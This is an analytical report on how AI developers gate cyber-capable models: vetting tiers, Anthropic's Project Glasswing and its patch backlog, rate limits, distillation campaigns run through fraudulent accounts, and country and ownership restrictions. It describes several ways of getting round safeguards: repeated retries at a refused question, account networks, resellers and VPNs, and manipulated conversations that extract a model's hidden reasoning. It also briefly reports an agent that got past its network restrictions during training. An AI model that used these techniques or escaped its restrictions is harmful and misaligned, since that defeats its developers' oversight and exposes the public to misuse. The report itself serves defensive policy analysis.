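The Blue tier gives ordinary defenders help that is of little use to attackers, so wrongly admitting an attacker does little harm. An attacker wrongly admitted to the Red tier gets a model that almost never refuses, which makes the defenders' head start less valuable.

Basing access on trust reduces users' privacy, because they hand over identity documents and the developer monitors their work more closely than other customers' work. Security teams' prompts are especially sensitive because they may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If a developer stores those prompts, anyone who steals them could use them to break into its customers' systems. OpenAI says that permissive models need more oversight, and it warned in April that customers whose data it doesn't keep, or who reach its models through another company's platform,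 might get limited access. The need for oversight is a good reason to check prompts for misuse, but a weaker reason to store them for long. A developer could delete harmless records after a few weeks and have an outside auditor confirm the deletion.

Vetting can also shut out independent researchers and small firms. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is practical but objects that it mainly protects companies that can afford expensive contracts. Those companies depend on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain without a security budget. These volunteers may receive a flood of reports from AI tools they don't have themselves.

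OpenAI tries to reach them in other ways. It admits individuals to Daybreak, and under its April plan it would serve small hospitals, schools and water companies through security firms that already work for them. It also pays for experts to help open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, this work has covered 41 projects and produced 858 findings and 263 patches, of which the maintainers have accepted 143. This helps, and expert review spares the volunteers many worthless reports. But 41 projects are a tiny part of the software that companies rely on, and a maintainer who gets this help still depends on OpenAI to choose the project.

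This raises the objection that a private company shouldn't decide who may defend themselves. OpenAI largely agrees, and promises clear, objective criteria and automated checks in place of personal judgement. Objective criteria reduce favouritism, but they favour people with the right paperwork, and a skilled researcher working under a pseudonym has very little of it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the decision. Shao describes the company's cyber models as part of a push to sell more to large companies, which are the easiest applicants to verify. American and British government institutes received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, but testing a model doesn't reveal whether the company treats applicants fairly. An independent body that heard appeals from refused applicants would address this more directly.

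Competition also gives some protection to applicants whom OpenAI refuses, because they can apply elsewhere. Google gives vetted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber restrictions, and Anthropic has a verification programme with three tiers. In the screening example, if three companies ran equally good checks and made unrelated mistakes, only about 100 of the 99,900 honest applicants would fail all three. But about 14 of the 100 attackers would pass at least one, compared with five if there were only one company. The companies probably look at much the same documents, though, so an honest applicant without the usual credentials could well fail every check.

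## Giving defenders access first: Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

OpenAI expects attackers to get strong cyber models soon, whether or not its own vetting works. If it is right, restricting a model can only delay attackers, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. The argument for differential access is that defenders who get a new ability first can fix the weaknesses that attackers would use it to exploit. Anthropic applied this idea in April 2026, when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing.

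### A race between repair and spread

Suppose a new model finds 1,000 flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain the software fix 20 a week, and attackers get an equally good model after 26 weeks. By then the maintainers will have fixed 520 flaws. A model that found 10,000 flaws wouldn't raise that number, although it would let them choose the worst 520. So

flaws fixed in time = the smaller of (flaws found) and (fixes per week × weeks of head start)

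To fix a flaw, somebody has to confirm and report it, the maintainers have to publish a repair (a patch), and users have to install it. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so people who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

The argument for giving defenders access first assumes that attackers would have found much the same flaws. If two strong models search the same code and find mostly different flaws, fixing the ones the first model found does little to stop an attacker who uses the second. Since an attacker may need only one flaw, fixing half the flaws in a system can reduce the risk by much less than half.

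### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

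Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners. Seven were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom) and two were security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could use the model to search their own code and open-source code.

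Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It donated another $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were to share as much as they could of what they learned, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

### Far more flaws found than fixed

The first results came on May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By October, partners had reported verifying at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This figure comes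 from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because the partners who answered may have been the ones with the most to report.

The partners mostly fix their own products in private. As the German news site KIberblick notes in *Glasswing* (2026), outsiders cannot see those fixes, so for most flaws nobody can compare the number found with the number fixed. They can be compared only for Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which has found about 5,500 verified flaws since April, 4% of the verified total.

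Anthropic (2026) publishes the open-source figures on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded some of the May totals. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* gives the number confirmed by then.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before anyone has checked them | 23,019 | 37,966 |
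| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Nearly seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Between the two dates, they patched about 23 a week and received about 149 new reports a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are false alarms and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But a patch counts as soon as maintainers release it, even if few users have installed it.

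The main obstacle is human labour. Outside security firms reproduce each flaw and write a report, and by November they had confirmed thousands of flaws that had not yet gone to maintainers. Some maintainers, already swamped by poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

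Maintainers gave priority to the most serious flaws. By May they had patched 75 of an estimated 530, or 14%, compared with about 2% of the rest.

Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This was about 700 a week, or 30 times the open-source rate, though the flaws may have been easier to fix. Anthropic says companies are faster because they don't have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The head start has therefore probably helped large software companies much more than volunteer projects.

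Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. If attackers will soon find a flaw anyway, three months of secrecy mostly benefits them. But maintainers who couldn't meet the longer deadline may miss the shorter one too, and attackers could then read about unfixed flaws.

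### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

Some independent observers immediately accepted Anthropic's reasoning, including the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

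Outside tests support Anthropic's claims about the model's ability. Britain's AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. But Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, and says that Mythos Preview's advantage is in finding the most sophisticated ones and exploiting them.

Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy. For flaws it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full details. Once it publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the code. A match shows that Anthropic didn't invent the finding afterwards, but not that the flaw was important.

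VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed the project since April. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all flaws published that year. Attackers had exploited only two. The low number could mean that the flaws were unimportant or that defenders repaired them in time.

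Garrity also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself listed twice, so the rise reflects repeated entries in Anthropic's own records. Garrity misread it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

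His criticism of unchecked reports is more convincing. In October, Anthropic began sending bug reports that no person had reviewed to open-source projects that asked for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings prove real, but that figure covers only findings that security firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Skipping the review gets reports out faster, but it leaves the checking to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

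### Unauthorised users on the first day

A group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Brew (2026). One member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's online location, using information hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2026). About two weeks later, the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

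Anthropic had chosen the organisations carefully, but each of them brought in employees and contractors, and Anthropic had contractors of its own. Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be 64% with 50 organisations and 98% with 200. A developer that wants more defenders repairing software therefore has to plan for leaks as well as try to prevent them.

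A leak of this kind ends defenders' head start only over the people who got in. Mythos Preview is a hosted model, so its operator can cut off their access, but two weeks is long enough for a hostile group to find and save many exploits. Anthropic had not yet shut out the group that got in, whether or not its monitoring had detected them.

### Who was left outside

While the Discord group was using the model, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and infrastructure, did not have access to it. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

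Anthropic responded by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring large suppliers is a sensible way to choose a few hundred organisations, because one repair at a large supplier protects all its customers. But it does little for a small hospital whose weak point is software that only it uses.

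OpenAI argued from the start for wider access with identity checks. Anthropic agreed in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such models, but wanted stronger safeguards first, so the two companies mostly disagree about timing. Flaws take longer to fix than to find, so wider access helps most when the new users can fix what they find. A company with its own programmers can do that, but another researcher scanning the same volunteer project may only add to its backlog of unfixed flaws.

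The UK government also appears to have lost access it once had. Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the tests before the release of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with a Claude model. AISI's earlier results were some of the best independent evidence of what Mythos could do.

### Access to later Mythos models

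On June 2, Anthropic said that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later, Axios reported on the launch of Claude Fable 5, which made a Mythos-class model public with dangerous cyber work blocked. Anthropic made the blocks deliberately broad, so they also stopped some legitimate security work. Only vetted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

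| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| June | Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners, with an interruption after a US government order |
| August | Mythos 5 | Business customers, but only through a tool that scans code |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | A small set of vetted organisations |
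| October | Mythos 5.1 | Security teams accepted into one of three access tiers |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | The same tiers, and vetted life scientists |

The August tool restricts what users can request rather than who can use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot instruct the model to write an exploit. Anthropic intends the tool for code that customers own. This is hard to enforce for open-source code, because anyone can copy it, and a precise description of an unfixed flaw is useful to an attacker even without an exploit.

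In October, Anthropic replaced the closed group with tiers that security teams can apply for (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents, and Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and the Glasswing partners moved into it. In a test with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 cyber tasks under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34. As with OpenAI's two tiers, applicants should face the strictest check when they move from defensive work to simulated attacks.

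Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. On November 30, it also opened the model to vetted U.S. public-sector security teams on a government cloud service (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

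### When other models caught up

In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. At least one company, OpenAI, probably had one sooner. In September, five months after Glasswing launched, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first public model rated Critical for cyberattacks.

By November, Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had similar scores on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, 61.7% and 61%, but the comparison is rough because the two companies used different tasks. Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, scored 76.3%. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, higher than Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on.

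The public can therefore already use models with these abilities, and only the safeguards keep attackers from using them fully. For open-source software, these abilities have spread faster than the repairs. Maintainers still have some time, until someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards or releases an equally capable model without them.

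## Rate limits and usage caps

Getting around a public model's safeguards usually takes many attempts, and a competitor who wants to copy the model needs many of its answers. A developer can slow both with a rate limit, which restricts the number of requests or tokens per minute, hour or day. It can also set a usage cap, which limits total use over a longer period such as a month.

### How a token bucket works

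Anthropic enforces the limits on its API with a method called a token bucket, as Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains. The tokens in the bucket are permits to send a request, not the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each account has a bucket that holds at most b permits, and the system adds r permits a minute until the bucket is full. Every request uses up one permit, and the system rejects requests that arrive when the bucket is empty. An account has at most b permits at the start of a period of T minutes and gains at most rT during it, so

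most requests in time T = b + rT

With b = 100 and r = 10, an account can send at most 700 requests in an hour and 14,500 in a day. The burst size b matters over a few minutes, but over days the maximum number of requests depends almost entirely on r.

A counter that resets every hour is simpler than a token bucket, but it allows bursts of up to twice its limit. If the limit is 600 requests an hour, someone can send 600 just before the reset and 600 just after, or 1,200 within two minutes. A token bucket that holds 600 requests and refills at 10 per minute would allow 620 in that time.

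### What each kind of limit bounds

The same arithmetic works for anything a developer can count.

| What the developer limits | Harm it bounds best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Repeated attempts to get a refused answer | One request can start a long task |
| Tokens | Bulk copying of a model's answers | A dangerous answer can be short |
| Agents running at once | Automated attack campaigns | A few fast agents can still do a lot |
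| Spending | Total use of an account, including a stolen one | Some attackers have large budgets or use other people's money |
| Sensitive actions, such as sending email or deleting files | Damage by a runaway agent before someone notices | One action may be bad enough |

Published request limits are far too high to stop someone from repeating a refused question. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer who has bought $5 of credit can send its Astra models 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute. Suppose again that a question draws out a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. If each try uses 200 tokens of input and 200 of output, the token limit allows 2,500 tries a minute, so an attacker can make 10,000 in four minutes, at a cost of $120 at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

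The same customer may spend at most $500 a month, which pays for about 42,000 tries, whereas the rate limit alone would allow 108 million. An account that repeats a refused question thousands of times should attract attention well before reaching the spending cap.

Output tokens are the natural thing to limit to prevent someone from copying a model, because the copier trains on what the model writes. But Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 400,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Opus 5.5, or 576 million a day if the customer can pay for them. Input limits allow more text than the stated number, because Anthropic doesn't count text its servers have already stored from earlier requests. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of it is already stored.

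A limit on parallel agents slows attacks that agents carry out by themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. With a quarter as many agents, the attack would have taken nearly six days if the work divided evenly, and some of the victims might have noticed in time. A limit on how fast agents start is much weaker. Anthropic accepts 300 requests a minute to create agents and sessions on its managed service, so a customer could start 10,000 in a little over half an hour if no other limit applied.

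Both companies also restrict how quickly an account's use can grow. For accounts using more than a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI's rule of thumb is an increase of at most 50% every 15 minutes. A customer could still get from one million to 40 million, the ceiling of the highest standard tier, in about two and a half hours. This gives the people who run the servers some warning but does little to stop a thief who is willing to wait. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. A stolen key comes with its owner's limits and good record, so low limits for new customers don't apply to it. The owner can limit the loss by setting a hard spending limit, which blocks further requests, whereas a spending alert only sends a message and lets requests continue.

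For a runaway agent, a limit on actions is more useful than a limit on tokens. In September, OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop a training job after an agent got past its network restrictions. An agent that sent one email a second for that long would send 9,000. With a bucket of ten emails, refilled at 20 an hour, it could send no more than 60. The limit must be outside the agent's control, for instance in the mail system, or the agent may find a way to change it.

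### Harm that needs only a few answers

These limits do little to prevent harm that needs only a few answers. A single reply can contain a working exploit, or the step someone was missing in a recipe for a poison.

Anthropic found a user who had spent about an hour with Claude Opus 5 drafting an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Claude helped with the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the dosing. The stated aim was to learn which gene to delete to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone keep or strengthen that gene's effect. An hour of drafting is ordinary use, so a cap low enough to prevent it would stop most people from doing any serious work with the model, and the user could still have finished the application the next day.

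### The price of another account

Even where volume matters, a limit applies to an account, and one person can have many. With k accounts the ceiling becomes

most requests in time T = k(b + rT)

Suppose someone needs to send a million requests and each account is limited to 1,000 a day. Using 1,000 accounts instead of one would cut the time from 1,000 days to one day. At $20 an account, that would cost $20,000, which is a lot for a lone criminal but very little for a company that trains large models.

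The cost also depends on how long the accounts survive. If the developer bans each one after D days on average, an account yields about rD requests. A task of N requests, at c dollars an account, then costs about

cost = c × N/(rD)

The million requests take 34 accounts and cost $680 if each account lasts 30 days, but 24,000 accounts and $480,000 if each lasts one hour. Halving either the limit or the time to a ban doubles the attacker's cost. However, a lower limit inconveniences every honest customer, while a faster ban affects only those the developer bans by mistake.

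Linking accounts to one another helps even more. If a developer can trace a whole network from any one account, a larger network is easier to shut down because it has more accounts that might be caught. Suppose each of the 1,000 accounts has a 1% chance of being caught on a given day. A developer that bans only the accounts it catches will remove about ten a day. One that can trace the whole network has a better than 99.99% chance of closing all 1,000 on the first day.

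Somebody else may pay the $20 list price, since Anthropic reports that the services supplying such accounts use stolen payment cards and login details. It also describes an operator of a research platform who regained access within days of a ban in May. A cap on each account is only a small obstacle when new identities are this easy to get.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The best evidence on how well caps work against a determined opponent comes from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs. They also consider it a safety problem, because the copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

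In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to hide them.

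Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a letter to senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba. In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to the company. The periods differ, so either the campaign accelerated sharply or the first count missed much of it. The September report also gives figures for four other companies.

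| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | About 850 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation | At least 280 |
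| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

The averages in the last column, which follow from Anthropic's counts, are strikingly low. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 1,000 requests a minute on the models that Alibaba copied, or 1.44 million a day, and Alibaba's accounts averaged less than one a minute even at the peak. Three accounts at that limit could have sent the same number of requests. Spending caps, lower limits on new accounts or the wish to look like ordinary customers probably account for the other thousands. At six requests a day, the Moonshot accounts would have passed under any cap that leaves a product usable. (They may have carried other traffic too, which would raise the average somewhat.)

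Moonshot's traffic was also hard to recognise because ordinary people had written the requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies to them as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

### How the developers found the campaigns

Anthropic detected the February campaigns through patterns across accounts rather than any one account's volume. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Some prompts would have looked harmless alone, but hundreds of accounts sent variations of them tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic then traced the accounts to companies through network addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched senior Moonshot employees' public profiles. It caught MiniMax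 before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The American government has since backed the accusations in a joint advisory. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and say that Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. The agencies advise watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. That would catch a careless team with a few subscriptions, but not a network whose accounts each send six requests a day.

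OpenAI has disclosed less about the size of the campaigns against it. In February it told Congress that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July and targeted the model's protected reasoning, which users normally can't see. The operators manipulated their conversations with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

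Outsiders can't check most of the figures, and the companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Still, two competing developers and three government agencies describe much the same methods, so the general picture is probably right.

### Making each answer worth less

Anthropic doesn't list lower rate limits among its countermeasures. In February it tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudulent accounts used most. It now tries to link a whole network of accounts to one organisation before acting, and asks for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. These measures have not fully worked. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

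OpenAI also bans linked accounts together, sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). At $20 each, replacing 10,000 accounts a week would cost $200,000 a week.

Both companies also try to make each answer less useful to someone trying to copy the model. OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, one on a stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that users see. According to 新智元, the first generally did better on cybersecurity tests, so hiding the reasoning withholds some of what a copier wants. Anthropic likewise has Claude summarise its reasoning. Since Claude Fable 5.1, it has also stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal its full reasoning.

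OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents such training as one layer of defence, alongside safeguards, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). If these figures are accurate, the training makes a rate limit 270 times as effective, because collecting a million pieces of reasoning would take 500 million requests instead of about 1.9 million. At 1,000 requests per $20 account, the cost would rise from about $37,000 to $10 million.

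But those rates are averages over many attacks, and a copier can choose the attacks that work best. Anthropic caught a company that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked. At a success rate of 0.2%, that many tests would produce about 24 successes. If even one of those techniques works reliably when repeated, the copier can again collect the million pieces of reasoning cheaply, until the developer notices the technique and blocks it.

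Safeguards on particular abilities seem to have worked better in at least one case. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards. The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu went on copying other models.

In Anthropic's own research, distillation brought large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A cap that halved the volume of a copying campaign might therefore leave the copied model nearly as good.

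### Why developers set caps

Developers cap usage for several reasons, most of which concern computing power and money. OpenAI lists preventing abuse first, but its example is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service, not someone seeking dangerous answers. Its other two reasons are fair access for customers and the load on its servers. Anthropic cites both misuse and capacity, and adds that limits keep customers from overspending by accident.

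The way the limits rise also suggests a commercial purpose. Once an OpenAI customer has bought $500 of credit in total, its monthly allowance is $200,000. The purchase is some evidence that the customer can pay, but it doesn't show what the customer intends to do. Limits also tend to loosen when a developer gets more computers. Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude along with a deal for computing capacity from SpaceX. More servers let a developer handle more use, but they don't make that use safer, so a developer that relies on a cap for safety needs a separate reason for raising it.

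Anthropic gives its clearest safety reason for rate limits in the case of new organisations, which it says may start below the standard limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. This suits the problem of networks that rely on new accounts. If the starting limit is a tenth of the normal one and each account lasts a day, the network needs ten times as many accounts for the same usage. However, the limits rise automatically as an account builds up a history, so a patient operator can open accounts early and use them lightly until their limits increase.

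OpenAI also recommends that businesses building products on its models set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user to prevent automated, high-volume misuse, with a hard stop or a human review for anyone who exceeds it. It suggests they consider reserving bulk processing and automatic posting on social media for customers they trust. A business that knows its users can set limits much closer to normal behavior than OpenAI can. The developer of a tutoring app, for example, has little reason to let a pupil send 5,000 requests a minute.

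Neither company's explanation of its limits includes a measurement of how much misuse they prevent. A developer could estimate this by giving a random half of its new accounts a lower limit for a month and counting the confirmed misuse in each half. But an attacker whose accounts got the lower limit would open more, and some of those would land in the other half. The lower limit would then seem to prevent more misuse than it did, because some of the misuse had only moved to the other half. Giving everyone the lower limit in alternate months would avoid this, but attackers could wait for the months with the higher limit.

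## Limits by country and nationality, and government approval of users

Developers and governments can limit exposure by place or nationality, as well as through usage caps that work the same way wherever a customer lives. They may do so because they expect more misuse from some countries, for example. Robotaxis are a useful precedent, because California's regulators have limited both where they drive and how many there are.

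### Robotaxis in San Francisco

A robotaxi company usually maps an area in detail and programs its cars to stay inside it. In June 2022, California allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only on certain streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy fog or rain. These limits reduce what ISO 26262 calls exposure, because the cars spend less time in situations where a fault would be dangerous.

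On August 10, 2023, the state allowed paid rides around the clock. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed. Each remaining car was as dangerous as before, because the cut changed only the number of cars, which ISO 26262 excludes from exposure.

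On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. If the full fleet would have met such a situation once a year on average, the chance of meeting one in the 45 days between the fleet cut and the crash would have been about 12% with the full fleet and 6% with half of it. Halving the fleet was worth doing, but it could not fix a flaw nobody had noticed. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

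The DMV could act in steps because it already had a permit system and Cruise knew where every car was. The operator of a hosted model, by contrast, has to infer a user's location from signals the user can often choose.

### How a service checks where its users are

| Signal | What it shows | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection seems to come from | A virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through another country |
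| Telephone number | Which country's network issued it | A rented foreign number |
| Payment card | The country of the bank | A foreign or prepaid card, or a reseller who pays |
| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | A foreign subsidiary, or shareholders who act for someone else |
| Nationality | Which country's passport the user holds | A borrowed or stolen identity |

Which of these signals matters depends on why the developer is limiting access. A French engineer on a business trip to Shanghai, for example, has a Chinese network address but a French card and passport. If the worry is that a government could force a company to hand over what it learns, the company's ownership matters most. The user's physical location usually matters more than the passport when the aim is to obey a local law.

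Resellers weaken these checks because they can get a customer past several at once. Suppose the network check misses 30% of excluded users, and the telephone and payment checks miss 40% each. If the mistakes were unrelated, 4.8% would get past all three. But a reseller can supply an account with a permitted telephone number and card attached, and forward the requests through a permitted country. If half the excluded users buy from such a reseller and the rest try alone, about 52% get in.

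Italy offers some evidence of how ordinary users, with no special skill at evasion and no aim beyond doing their work, respond to a country block. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for most of April 2023, after Italy's data protection authority intervened. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting round blocks.

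### Supported countries and foreign owners

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their models, and neither list includes China or Russia. In July 2024, OpenAI increased its efforts to block API traffic from unsupported places. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said at the time that what it offered customers in China had not changed. A developer that sells through partners therefore needs its partners to apply the same list.

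A list of countries also leaves out foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company could set up an office in Singapore and sign up there under its own name without breaking any rule about location. In September 2025, Anthropic closed this gap by barring companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that such owners could face legal pressure to share data with their governments, and might use Claude to develop competing models.

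A limit on ownership share alone can miss indirect control. A parent that owns 60% of a holding company, which in turn owns 60% of the customer, controls the customer, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners and the holding company can outvote the customer's other owners. Yet multiplying the two stakes gives the parent a 36% share, which appears to be below the 50% limit. Anthropic's rule refers to control as well as to the 50% share, so it should cover this case. A 49% stake combined with a private voting agreement is much harder to detect.

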